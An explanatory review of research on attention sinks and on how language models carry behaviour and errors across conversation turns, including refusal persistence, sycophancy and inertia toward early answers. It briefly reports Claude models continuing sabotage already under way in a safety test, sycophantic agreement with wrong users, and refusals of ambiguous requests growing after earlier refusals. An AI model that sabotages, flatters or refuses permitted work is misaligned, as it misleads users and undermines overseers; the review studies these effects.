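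Rizwan and colleagues describe a rival to the view that sinks are empty, in which the model stores information in a sink and retrieves it later. *BOS Summary* (2026), which is about models that read both images and text, cites work arguing that the sink encodes global information that shapes the output. This could be true of some sinks, since they also occur on image patches, full stops and line breaks. But the first token in an ordinary chat model can't store information about the conversation, because attention in these models only runs backwards. The first token can attend only to itself, so its activations can't contain anything about guests the user mentions later.

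### What happens when the first tokens disappear

The term "attention sink" comes from Xiao, Tian and colleagues' 2023 paper, *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. They wanted chatbots to run for days without running out of memory. Keeping only the most recent tokens in the cache saves memory, but the models broke down once the first tokens dropped out.

Xiao and colleagues measured the damage with perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between. On a book of 65,000 tokens, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 when it kept only the latest 1,024 tokens, and 5.40 when it kept the first four tokens and the latest 1,020.

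The opening tokens matter mainly because they absorb attention, and their content makes little difference. When the researchers replaced the first four tokens with four line breaks, perplexity was 5.60, almost as good as with the original tokens. Without a sink, the weights on all the other tokens jump, just as the output in the example above jumped from 0.74 to 3.5, and later layers receive numbers unlike those in training.

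Models from four families could process up to 4 million tokens when they kept only the first four tokens and a window of recent ones. This did not give them a longer memory, because they lost everything in between. An assistant that ran this way would eventually lose all of the woman's first messages but keep its attention sink and still write fluently, so having a sink is separate from remembering how the conversation started.

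Xiao and colleagues attributed sinks to the rule that attention weights must sum to one. Gu and colleagues tested this by replacing softmax with a sigmoid function, which weighs each token independently. In models with a billion parameters, the sink score fell from 45 to 2.5 percent, and predictions became only slightly worse. When they made the sigmoid weights of a smaller model sum to one, the sink returned.

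### Why the first token?

The sum-to-one rule explains why a head needs a sink, but not why the first token becomes one. Xiao and colleagues suggested that it does simply because all later tokens can attend to it. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues, 2026) gives a more specific account, separating the effects of the start marker, the position number and the fact that the first token can attend only to itself.

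The start marker helps to create a sink but isn't necessary. When it was moved to 16th place in Llama-2-7B, 76 percent of heads had a sink on it, but 92 percent had one on whatever token was now first. Changing the position number in the first token's key made little difference, but forcing the 16th token to attend only to itself raised the share of heads with a sink on that token from 0.1 to 74 percent in Llama-3.2-3B. Across five models, doing this in just three early layers produced at least 90 percent of the effect.

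Kiya and colleagues attribute this to what they call value-non-mixing. An attention head's output for a token normally mixes the values of several tokens, but a token that attends only to itself passes on its own value unmixed. The early layers then give that token massive activations (a few internal numbers far larger than the rest), and later layers attend to it heavily.

Repeating one token from the start of a text is another way to test this, because mixing identical values in any proportion gives the same value. Kiya and colleagues gave models sequences of 64 identical tokens, then similar sequences with one different token in first, second or third place, all without a start marker. The table shows the percentage of heads with a sink on the first token.

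| Model | Ordinary text | One token repeated | One different token inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 93 | 0 | 68–80 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 92 | 0 | 69–80 |
| Qwen2-7B | 82 | 0 | 42–55 |
| Mistral-7B | 3 | 0 | 7–16 |
| Pythia-1B | 73 | 0 | 0–1 |

The zeros are consistent with the account because the score counts only attention to the first token. In Llama-3.2-3B, all the identical tokens had massive activations and shared the attention between them, so none stood out. Once a different token appears, the tokens after it mix two different values and lose their massive activations, which leaves the sink at the start.

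The account fits some models better than others. In Mistral-7B, 98 percent of heads had a sink on the first token when the start marker was present, compared with 3 percent without it, so a weak result here is unsurprising. Pythia-1B is harder to explain because it has a strong sink in ordinary text but almost none in this test. Kiya and colleagues do not determine why.

### When one word repeats hundreds of times

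A repeated word can also become a sink in the middle of a text. In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) found that as a word repeats, the overall size of its activations (the norm) grows until it is about as large as the first token's. Later layers then give the repeated word the kind of attention they normally give the first token.

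The process is gradual because the earlier text loses its influence only as the copies accumulate. Suppose ten ordinary tokens come before the repeated word, and a head in the first layer gives every token the same score. After ten copies, half of the head's attention still goes to the ordinary text. After 990 copies, only 1 percent does. Yona and colleagues prove that, as the number of copies grows, the model's representation of the last one approaches its representation of the word with nothing before it, as if it were the first token.

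To test whether the same mechanism acts on the first token and on repeated words, the researchers looked for the neurons that contributed most to the first token's large norm. They found one or two in an early layer of each of four models. When they set the output of these neurons to zero (an ablation) and ran the model again, the norms of the first token and of the repeated words both shrank. This is better evidence than the similarity in attention, because it shows that the same neurons help cause both effects.

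The models needed between 450 and 4,000 repetitions. Some words, including "dust", never became sinks in Llama 2, so repetition alone isn't enough.

A word that becomes a sink in this way can make the model's output diverge from what the user asked for. This is nearly the opposite of perseveration, since the model stops repeating a word it was supposed to repeat. Yona and colleagues also held a sink neuron at its ordinary level for every token after the first. In their example, the model went back to repeating the word, and its scores on standard tests changed by less than two points. They gave examples but did not measure how often the fix works.

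Models probably can't escape ordinary loops this way. On Kiya and colleagues' account, repeating a ten-word sentence would not produce the same state, because each token's output would still mix the values of different words.

### Do the studies of repeated tokens disagree?

Gu and colleagues reported a seemingly opposite result, in which the sink disappeared from Llama and Mistral models when one token filled the whole text. GPT2-XL, however, kept it in 62 percent of its heads. *Attention Needs to Focus* (Fu, Song and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that GPT-2 kept its sink while Llama 2 and Bloom lost theirs.

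The researchers disagree mostly because they measured different things. Yona and colleagues looked at all the repeated tokens and found that they had become sinks, while Gu and colleagues counted only the first token, which no longer stood out. Gu and colleagues' texts also contained only the repeated token, so the copies had no earlier text to outweigh. This probably explains why they saw the effect with far fewer copies.

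GPT-2 is different because of how it represents word order. It adds a position-specific list of numbers to each token, so the first "the" differs from the second. Llama uses rotary position embedding (RoPE), which only changes the attention scores between tokens according to their distance. Gu and colleagues prove that with RoPE, if the input is one token repeated and the first copy has massive activations, all the copies do. The copies enter the first layer with the same value, and an average of identical values is that same value whatever the weights, so the copies leave that layer, and every later one, identical.

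OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS keeps its attention sink even when a token repeats. Fu and colleagues attribute this to a learned number in each head that takes a share of the attention weight, as an extra token would. The weights on the real tokens then sum to less than one, and their total depends on how many real tokens there are, so identical tokens no longer produce identical outputs.

Position encoding doesn't fully explain attention sinks, though. All five models that Kiya and colleagues tested use RoPE, but their sinks ranged from almost absent to strong. Gu and colleagues found that sinks formed in ordinary text with every position encoding they tried, and even without one.

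### Models without sinks

If attention sinks caused repetition or fixation, removing them should reduce both. Developers have built models with much weaker sinks, mainly to make them more efficient or better at handling long texts.

Qiu and colleagues added a gate that lets each head turn down its own output, so it no longer needs a sink to do this. The first token's share of attention fell from 46.7 to 4.8 percent. On RULER, a test of finding and using information in long texts, the gated model scored 58.8 at 128,000 tokens and the ordinary one scored 31.7. However, RULER does not test whether a model drops outdated information.

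Fu and colleagues' Lazy Attention changes softmax by subtracting an offset from each weight and setting any negative result to zero. The offset starts training at one divided by the number of tokens, which is the weight each token would get from a head that spreads its attention evenly, so such a head adds nothing. In their comparison, the first token's share of attention fell from 5.46 to 0.18 percent, while average accuracy barely changed, from 45.5 to 45.7 percent. These results concern prediction and accuracy, so they don't show whether the model would repeat itself less.

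The AI company MiniMax also tried a learned sink like the one in GPT-OSS, but *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that the first token remained the main sink in several heads, and the developers left the feature out. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) reports a similar concentration on the first token in Mamba, a model that does not use softmax attention. The sum-to-one rule may therefore be only one of several causes of sinks.

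The nearest thing to a test of repetition comes from Duan and colleagues, who tried to provoke several models into loops. GPT-OSS-20B looped on 22 percent of their problems, compared with 27 percent for Qwen3-14B and 15 percent for a version of Qwen3-8B that DeepSeek had trained to reason. So a dedicated sink doesn't prevent loops. We can't tell from this comparison whether it makes them rarer, because the models also differ in size and training.

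Rizwan and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment, but on models with only about a million parameters. They trained the same design in two ways, either to predict every token in a text or only to answer a question at the end. The first token received 31.6 percent of attention in the first case and 4.9 percent in the second. The models recalled facts from the text about equally well, with 32.0 and 33.3 percent correct. This suggests the sink neither helped nor hurt recall, although a model that named any of the candidate answers in the text would have scored 25 percent. Adding a gate gave no clear result, because the sink varied more between training runs of the same design than between designs.

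### Could sinks still contribute to fixation?

The evidence suggests that attention to the start of the text doesn't cause verbatim loops. Xu and colleagues' LoopGuard deletes repeated text but keeps a short stretch at the start of the context, so the loops it ended stopped with the attention sink still in place.

The evidence for a link is stronger for recall of early information. Models often recall facts from the beginning and end of a long text better than those in the middle. Salvatore and colleagues (2025), cited by Kiya and colleagues, trained models from scratch on memory tasks. The advantage for early items arose mainly from tasks that required the model to remember everything equally well, but the formation of sinks also influenced it. Wu and colleagues (2025) trace both sinks and the bias towards early text to the rule that tokens cannot attend to later ones. If they are right,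 a model could have a strong sink and also favour early messages without the sink being the cause.

Even so, Rizwan and colleagues note that large models usually recall the end of a text better than the beginning. This is hard to reconcile with a general fixation on the start, and more consistent with early instructions gradually losing influence.

Sinks could also affect a conversation indirectly, by controlling how much each head contributes to the output. With a weaker sink, a head that copies earlier text, such as an induction head, would copy more of an outdated answer. Attention to the first token would be a poor measure of this effect, because the outdated answer is elsewhere in the context. A researcher would need to multiply each attention weight by the size of the token's value vector, or delete the old answer and see what changes.

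Nobody has yet tested this directly in conversation. Researchers would need to train the same model with and without a gate, give both versions long conversations in which an early fact changes, and count how often each goes back to the old fact. They would also need to check how much attention the old fact itself received, since a gate changes how heads use every token. Evidence is also missing for very long conversations. Rizwan and colleagues report that the developers of Kimi K3, a model with gated attention and a million-token context window, published its benchmark scores but no measurements of its sinks.

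## Does a behaviour in one turn make the same behaviour likelier in the next?

Suppose the woman planning the dinner asks whether a guest on heart medication can drink the wine, and the assistant declines to answer. She then asks whether a dessert with raw egg is safe for a pregnant guest, and it declines again. This may be carryover, meaning that the first refusal made the second more likely. But both questions are about health, so the assistant might have refused the second even in a new conversation.

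In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) measured how often models repeat a behaviour from one answer to the next. They found that refusals in particular came in long runs, and linked this to the geometry of the models' activations. Much of the repetition in refusals probably comes from asking similar questions in a row. Experiments that plant or edit earlier replies are better evidence, and they suggest that behaviour does carry over between turns, but how much varies a lot between models.

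### How the study measured carryover

Simhi and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Llama-3.1-8B on three behaviours, using two datasets for each. They tested hallucination, which here means any wrong answer, with factual questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. They tested refusal with SORRY-Bench and Do-Not-Answer, which mostly contain requests that a model should arguably turn down.

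In the two sycophancy datasets, the user proposes an answer and asks whether the model agrees. In S-neg, the user claims expertise but is wrong, and a model that agrees counts as sycophantic. In S-pos, the user is right but apologises for usually being wrong, and a model that fails to confirm the answer counts as sycophantic.

Each model had 100 conversations of 20 alternating turns on each dataset. To keep the conversations coherent, the researchers ordered each dataset by starting with a random question and repeatedly adding the most similar one left, then used a run of neighbouring questions for each conversation. Each conversation opened with an example exchange, which in the refusal datasets was a refusal. A program classified the answers by looking for phrases such as "I'm sorry". It misclassified about 6.5 percent of the 900 answers that were checked by hand.

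The researchers treated each conversation as a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with probabilities that depend only on its current state. The two states here are whether or not the latest answer shows the behaviour. On SORRY-Bench, averaged over the three models, after a refusal the next answer was also a refusal with probability 0.90, and after a non-refusal the next was also a non-refusal with probability 0.67. Their sum, 1.57, is called the trace.

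If each answer did not depend on the previous one, the trace would be 1. For example, a model that refused 70 percent of the time regardless of its last answer would repeat a refusal with probability 0.7 and a non-refusal with probability 0.3, which sum to 1. A trace above 1 means that the behaviour is more likely after a turn that shows it than after one that doesn't.

The amount above 1 determines how quickly the effect of an answer fades. On SORRY-Bench, the chance of a refusal was 0.90 after a refusal and 0.33 after a non-refusal, a difference of 0.57. This is the chain's second eigenvalue, so the difference is multiplied by 0.57 with each further answer, falling to 0.32 after two answers and about 0.06 after five. By then, a refusal is only about six percentage points more likely if the original answer was a refusal than if it wasn't. The real decline may be a little slower, because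 Simhi and colleagues found that answers two and three steps back still helped to predict the next one, though much less than the latest answer did.

The table gives the traces, including those from a second experiment in which the researchers shuffled the questions.

| Dataset | Behaviour | Open models, similar questions | Open models, shuffled questions | GPT-5, similar questions | Claude Opus 4.5, similar questions |
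|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Hallucination | 1.13 | 1.00 | 1.14 | 1.10 |
| TriviaQA | Hallucination | 1.12 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusal | 1.57 | 1.09 | – | – |
| Do-Not-Answer | Refusal | 1.59 | 1.04 | – | – |
| S-pos | Sycophancy | 1.33 | 1.12 | 1.23 | 1.40 |
| S-neg | Sycophancy | 1.14 | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.99 |

With similar questions, the mean trace for the open models was 1.31. Refusal persisted most and hallucination least. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since replaced, gave broadly similar results on four datasets. Simhi and colleagues did not test these two commercial models on refusal, the behaviour that persisted most in the open models, because the providers' own filters can block such requests.

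### The geometric trap

Simhi and colleagues also looked for an internal counterpart to this persistence in the open models. They recorded the activations at the first token of each answer, in a layer about 85 percent of the way through the network, and averaged them separately for answers with and without the behaviour. Each average is a vector, and the angle between the two vectors measures how differently the model represents the two kinds of answer. The angle was 34 to 67 degrees for refusal, 15 to 28 for sycophancy and 6 to 14 for hallucination.

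Across the 18 pairs of model and dataset, the rank correlation between this angle and the trace was 0.78, where 1 would mean that the pairs fell in the same order on both measures. The researchers also found that when a model switched behaviour, its activations rotated only 77 percent of the way from one average to the other. They describe this as a geometric trap, in which a wide angle makes it harder for the model to leave a behaviour, and its activations still partly reflect the old behaviour after it does.

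The correlation is weaker evidence than it would be with 18 independent data points. The points cluster by behaviour, with refusal high on both measures and hallucination low on both, so they are closer to three observations. Any other difference between refusals and factual mistakes could produce the same order. For instance, many refusals open with stock phrases, while a wrong answer to a trivia question begins much like a right one. This alone could make the angle wider for refusals, even if history has no effect.

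The rotations don't fit the idea of a trap very well either. They were least complete for hallucination, at 48 to 71 percent, even though hallucination persisted least. On SORRY-Bench, where the trace was among the highest, they were 94 percent complete. The effect of shuffling the questions is stronger evidence against the idea, because the traces fell close to 1 while the angles stayed almost unchanged. A wide angle therefore isn't enough to keep a model in a behaviour. Simhi and colleagues acknowledge that their correlation doesn't show causation.

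### Similar questions get similar answers

A model could produce a trace as high as the ones for refusal even if its previous answers had no influence on the next. Suppose a model judges each request on its own, refusing 90 percent of those in the more harmful half of a dataset and 10 percent of those in the milder half. If similar requests are next to each other, a refused request has a 90 percent chance of being from the harmful half, and the next one is almost certainly from the same half. The chance of another refusal is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82. The chance that a non-refusal follows a non-refusal is also 0.82, so the trace is 1.64, which is higher than any in the table.

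Shuffling the requests would bring this model's trace down to 1. In the real experiment, shuffling lowered the mean trace from 1.31 to 1.06. Simhi and colleagues conclude that carryover depends on a coherent topic. But shuffling also separates requests that the model would have refused anyway, so the drop is expected under either explanation. Their test of alternating between two topics has the same problem. The correlation between angle and trace disappeared, but returned when they looked only at questions that immediately followed another on the same topic. A neighbouring question on the same topic could matter because of how the model answered it, or because it is about equally hard or harmful.

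The paper includes a better test, which compares Llama's answers to the same question after different previous answers. In this test, the previous answer was associated with a difference in the chance of refusing of 17 percentage points on SORRY-Bench (a trace of 1.17) and 5 points on Do-Not-Answer (a trace of 1.05), compared with 57 and 59 points in the main results. The comparison isn't exact, because the main results are averages over three models, but the gap is large.

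Sycophancy's traces remained higher, at 1.20 on S-pos and 1.13 on S-neg, while hallucination's fell to 1.03 on both of its datasets. Refusal was therefore no longer clearly the most persistent behaviour. It may have led in the main results mostly because sorting requests by similarity is good at grouping together the ones that models refuse.

Llama's answers to repeated questions also suggest that the question usually matters more than the history. Sampling was greedy, so Llama could answer the same question differently only if the context differed. Llama refused some repeated refusal requests in one conversation but not in another. This happened with 10 percent of those from SORRY-Bench and 16 percent of those from Do-Not-Answer. The figure was higher for S-pos, at 33 percent.

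Holding the question fixed removes most of the confound, but the researchers still didn't choose which answer came before it. A conversation that led to a refusal may have differed in other ways from one that didn't. Researchers can fix this by asking each question alone, then asking it again after a previous answer they choose.

### What earlier refusals do

Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Same Request, Different Boundary*, tested this on cybersecurity requests with eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6. On 50 ambiguous requests, the models complied 75.3 percent of the time when shown the request alone. Compliance fell to 57.8 percent after the researchers inserted a history of the assistant refusing the same request twice. On plainly harmless requests, the models still complied 397 times out of 400. Earlier refusals therefore seem to matter mainly when a request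 is ambiguous.

These inserted refusals concerned the same request that the model then had to answer, so the models may only have been keeping to an earlier decision. An earlier refusal of an unrelated request is a better test of whether one refusal makes another more likely. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested this in nine models, using requests for critical opinions about institutions. After an unrelated refusal, compliance fell significantly in five models, by 12 to 31 percentage points, but rose by 17 points in Claude Opus 5 and 11 points in Claude Opus 4.5.

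An earlier refusal can therefore make the next one less likely, including in one of the two commercial models that Simhi and colleagues tested without the refusal datasets. Part of the fall in compliance in the other models may not be due to the earlier refusal, because compliance with the later request was also lower in all nine models when Jordan opened with a harmless question that the model answered.

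Models don't necessarily continue a behaviour already in the conversation history. When the UK AI Security Institute gave Claude models histories in which sabotage was already under way, the models actively continued it in 0 to 7 percent of cases, depending on the model.

A model may also treat an inserted reply differently from one it wrote. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted text that argued against a model's usual preferences, such as a preference for one kind of video game. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9 to 35 percent of these insertions as not its own, depending on where they were, and it never misidentified text it had written. It also often went back to its usual preference without identifying the text as foreign. Experiments with planted histories could therefore underestimate carryover, if a model drops an inserted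 reply that it would have followed had it written the reply itself.

### Do errors lead to more errors?

The clearest evidence of carryover comes from mistakes on a very simple task. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a long list of common words, each with a number. In each turn, the user named a word and the model had to add its number to a running total. An answer counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so one mistake didn't automatically make later answers wrong.

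Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first step, but more than half of its attempts had an error within 15 steps. A model that was right 99 percent of the time at every step would get through 69 steps without an error in about half of its attempts, because 0.99⁶⁹ is about 0.5. Qwen3-32B's accuracy must therefore have fallen as the task went on. This could be because long contexts are harder to use, or because the model's earlier mistakes make new ones more likely, which Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning.

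To separate these explanations, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with ones they had written, varying the share that were wrong while keeping the length and format the same. Length had some effect on its own, since models were somewhat less accurate at turn 100 than at the start even with an error-free history. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. Greater size largely solved the problem of length but not self-conditioning. Very large models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but they still got worse when the history contained errors.

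This design avoids the confound in Simhi and colleagues' main results, because the experimenters decided how many earlier answers were wrong. Their proposed explanation is that a language model learns in training to continue its context in the most likely way. This helps when the context contains good examples, but after many wrong answers, another wrong answer is a likely continuation.

Qwen3 models that reasoned in writing before each answer didn't show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the right result instead of continuing the pattern. Another possible reason they give is that the software removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model worked out each step without referring back to its old answers. In models without this kind of reasoning, removing earlier history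 also reduced the effect, but telling them to check their answers didn't eliminate it.

Written reasoning doesn't fully solve the problem, however. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Contextual Drag* that reasoning models still do worse on a problem after seeing wrong draft solutions to it. Performance dropped sharply in small open models, but only slightly or not at all in GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In the running-total task, a model can ignore its past mistakes and look up the next number, but a wrong draft gives it steps to follow to the wrong solution.

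### Removing a model's own replies

If a model's earlier replies often cause mistakes in its later ones, removing them should help. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, using tasks such as coding and arithmetic in which the user reveals the requirements over several messages. They replaced all of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" and had it write the final answer again. Across five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, this raised scores by an average of only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a smaller set of 264 conversations, scores rose by about 0.07 whether the placeholder was a single word or as long as the original reply, so a shorter context doesn't explain the gain.

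The average effect is small, but some replies mattered a great deal. Li and colleagues took 237 conversations in which a model had done worse than when it received all the requirements at once, and replaced one reply at a time. Most replacements changed nothing, but in 64 percent of the conversations at least one improved the result. Because they tried about six replacements per conversation, some of these improvements may be due to chance.

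Keeping their own earlier replies in the context seems to hurt older and smaller models more. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), it lowered final success from 90 to 69 percent for GPT-4o-mini and from 35 to 6 percent for Mistral-7B. Mistral's failures seemed to carry over from earlier turns, because with its replies in the context it tended to keep saying it needed more information, even at the last turn, whereas without them it answered. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) reports that errors and habits of style spread from one reply to the next, and that replacing earlier replies with one-sentence summaries often preserved quality.

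Deleting a mistake is riskier when the model is an agent, because the mistake may have changed something outside the conversation. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, point out that Sinha and colleagues' task had no such outside world. Pakhomov's team stopped agents that had just entered a wrong value in a planning task, edited the history, and let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 take over. With a truthful note about the mistake, 66 percent of the next few values ended up correct, compared with 51 percent with a note of the same length but no useful content. When the researchers instead rewrote the history so that the agent appeared to have entered the right value, but left the wrong one in place, the share fell from 50 to 44 percent, even though the correct value was now in the context.

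## Why do models keep to an early answer when new information arrives?

In the dinner example, the assistant worked out the risotto for eight people before it learned that two had cancelled. Much of what researchers know about this kind of failure comes from experiments that give the model a task one piece at a time. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) found that models did far worse this way than when they received the whole task at once. The models tended to guess the missing details, answer too soon, and then build on that answer.

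Later studies agree that a model's own earlier replies contribute to the problem, but disagree on how much. Clearing old replies often helps, especially with agents, but it also deletes information the model needs.

### One task in several messages

Laban and colleagues took 600 tasks from standard tests, including coding, database queries and school mathematics problems, and split each into short pieces. In one problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but two melt every 15 minutes. How long does he need to make 60? In the split version, the first message asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add his speed, the target and the melting rate. A model given everything except the melting rate will answer three hours. Once it receives that rate, it has to start again, because Jay loses eight snowballs an hour, so he gains only 12 and needs five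 hours.

GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one piece of the task per message. The tested model could attempt an answer at any turn, and only its best attempt counted, which favoured the version that split the task across messages. With 15 models and ten runs of each task, the experiment produced more than 200,000 conversations.

To check that the splitting had not lost any information, the researchers also listed all the pieces in a single message. With this list, models scored 95.1 percent of what they had scored with the original wording. When the same pieces were spread over several messages, scores fell by an average of 39 percent, and every model did worse on every task. In a follow-up with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two messages were enough to cause a large drop, although the tasks in that test were unusually complex.

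A model's average score can fall because it has lost ability or because it has become less reliable. Suppose a model solves the same nine out of ten problems on every run, for an average of 90 percent. If it lost the ability to solve three of them, its average would fall to 60 percent. The average would also fall to 60 percent if the model could still solve all nine, but each in only two runs out of three.

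Laban and colleagues measured ability by a model's 90th-percentile score over ten runs of a task, and unreliability by the gap between its 90th and 10th percentiles. Splitting the tasks lowered ability by 16 percent and raised unreliability by 112 percent, so good and bad runs of the same task were about 50 points apart. The models could usually still do the task, but their success depended on how the conversation went.

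Lowering the temperature to zero did not solve this. For GPT-4o, it shrank the gap between good and bad runs to 2.8 points when the model got the whole task at once, but the gap stayed at about 30 points when the task was split across messages. Even at temperature zero, commercial models don't always produce the same text from the same input, and one different token in an early reply can change everything after it.

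The loss disappeared in a task where early answers don't need revising. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated a document about as well when it arrived two sentences at a time as when they received it all at once. A translation of the first two sentences stays correct whatever comes next, whereas the answer "three hours" in the snowball problem becomes wrong once the model is told that snowballs melt.

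### Have newer models improved?

Laban's team later repeated the test with models from GPT-5 onwards. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that the average loss shrank from 39 to 33 percent, and that some models lost only 10 to 20 percent on Python tasks. Laban suspects losses are larger with real users, who change their minds halfway through.

In September 2026, Li and colleagues tested still newer models on split tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 0.137 and Grok 4.5 lost 0.164, compared with 0.193 for the older GPT-4o. These are absolute drops in score, so they can't be compared directly with the 33 percent, which is relative to the original score. The size of the drop also depends on the set-up. GPT-4o lost 0.28 in the original experiment, which used a higher temperature and a different scoring rule. Newer models seem to lose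 less, but all five in this test still did worse when the task came in pieces.

*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested models that look up documents before answering and reports that at least one kept nearly all of its single-message performance in conversation. Some of the other systems did worse as soon as the question was reworded as conversational clues, which suggests that the wording caused the loss rather than inertia. Others found the evidence they needed but failed to use it over several turns, which could be inertia.

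### Does the model copy its last answer?

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, attribute most of these failures to models building on their own earlier reasoning. In one example, a user changes the budget for a trip, but the model keeps its earlier plan of hailing a ride. It suggests finding people to share the car, although the user is in a hurry.

To measure this inertia, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o compare each final answer with the reply before it and grade the similarity of the reasoning as weak, moderate or strong. It graded most pairs as strongly similar. The grades followed almost the same pattern whether the conversation ended with a right or a wrong answer. Chen and colleagues therefore call inertia indiscriminate, because models seem to rely on their earlier reasoning to the same degree in both cases.

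A model that solved the same problem twice, without seeing its first solution, would probably use similar steps both times, so similarity alone doesn't prove that it copied its earlier answer. A better test would compare the later answer with one the model writes after someone deletes the earlier reply.

GPT-4o also classified the causes of failure on problems that the models usually solved when they got all the information at once. It traced 70 to 90 percent of the failures to earlier replies, some of which were wrong and others reasonable when written but misleading later. It attributed the rest to new mistakes in the last turn.

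Li and colleagues' experiment, which replaced the models' earlier replies with a placeholder, suggests a much smaller effect. Splitting the tasks lowered the five models' scores by an average of 0.186, and the placeholder recovered only 0.027, about a seventh of the loss. A judge that reads a failed conversation can find a bad reply but can't tell whether the model would have succeeded without it. Removing replies tests this directly, but it removes useful replies along with harmful ones.

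Both effects appeared in tasks with a single right answer. The replacement turned 303 of 595 failures into successes, but also 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because a model can give a different answer when it tries again. The overall effect depended on the task. Scores rose by 0.223 in tasks that required calling software functions and fell by 0.133 in coding, perhaps because the deleted replies contained the program the model was working on.

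### What happens when the user corrects the model?

Chen and colleagues also tested conversations in which the user began with a complete mathematics problem containing some wrong values, then corrected them one at a time. Four small open models each did better with these corrections than when the information came in pieces, ending with the right answer in 59 to 81 percent of conversations compared with 47 to 77 percent. A correction may be easier to use because it identifies the value to replace, whereas a model given a new detail has to work out which earlier assumption it contradicts.

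Corrections also fail in real conversations. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* used Claude Haiku 4.5 to examine 729 replies that GPT-5.2 wrote to continue logged chats. Claude flagged 104 of them (14 percent) as harmed by something in an earlier reply. In the most common type of failure, with 39 cases, GPT-5.2 kept to the content or approach of an earlier reply even though the user had corrected it or added details.

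One user had code that mapped complex data with UMAP and asked the model to use a different method, t-SNE, instead. The model switched to t-SNE but kept a setting it had chosen for UMAP, which introduced a bug. It had accepted the change without working out what other parts of the code it affected.

The researchers then replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and had GPT-5.2 answer again. All 96 flagged cases in the three main categories disappeared. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the judge was looking for material carried over from earlier replies, and the unrelated text contained nothing relevant to carry over.

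Models can also change things they should have kept. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) followed six models as users changed the requirements for a program over eight turns. Depending on the model, 40 to 73 percent of the programs lost something that had worked earlier, and later turns rarely restored it. Training a model simply to distrust its earlier replies could make this worse.

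### Training with single-message answers

Chen and colleagues tried to make models rely on their earlier replies more selectively. They collected conversations in which a model did worse than when it received all the information in one message, and had the model write several final answers to each. They rewarded answers for being correct and gave a smaller reward, called the single-turn anchor, for resembling what the original model would write if it saw only the complete problem.

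To calculate the anchor, they gave the original model the complete problem without the conversation and recorded the probability it assigned to each token of the new answer. The reward is the geometric mean of these probabilities. For a three-token answer with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, the reward is the cube root of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.4, or 0.66. An answer that continues an old mistake gets a lower reward, because a model that never saw the mistake would be unlikely to write that answer.

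The table shows the percentage of correct answers for two of the four models, with a comparison to reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers.

| Model and test | Before training | Correctness reward only | With anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, maths in pieces | 77.2 | 83.9 | 90.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, code in pieces | 37.0 | 47.2 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, maths with corrections | 81.4 | 88.2 | 89.8 |
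| Qwen2.5-7B, maths in pieces | 63.8 | 80.3 | 85.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, code in pieces | 31.2 | 33.6 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths with corrections | 66.9 | 83.6 | 82.2 |

The models trained only on mathematics but also improved at coding, which suggests that they learned something more general. The anchor helped most when information came in pieces. With corrections, rewarding correct answers was enough to produce most of the gain. After the anchor training, answers still closely resembled the previous reply in conversations that had originally gone well, but less so in those that had gone badly.

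Training the models on pairs of right and wrong answers was riskier. It made all four worse at handling corrections, and Llama-3.2-3B fell from 58.5 to 36.8 percent.

### Agents that imitate themselves

As an agent works, its context fills up with its own earlier actions. Models are good at following the worked examples that developers often put in prompts. Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* that agents also treat their own earlier actions as examples to follow, even when those actions were bad.

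Their evidence includes a pattern they call diagonal attention. When a model writes the tenth token of a reply, for instance, it attends strongly to tokens around the tenth position in its earlier replies. On a chart of current tokens against earlier ones, these high weights form diagonal lines. As the history grew, the share of attention going to the model's earlier replies rose steadily, while the share going to messages from the environment, which take the place of the user's, stayed about level. The rise doesn't seem to come only from having more replies to attend to, since the environment's messages accumulated at the same rate.

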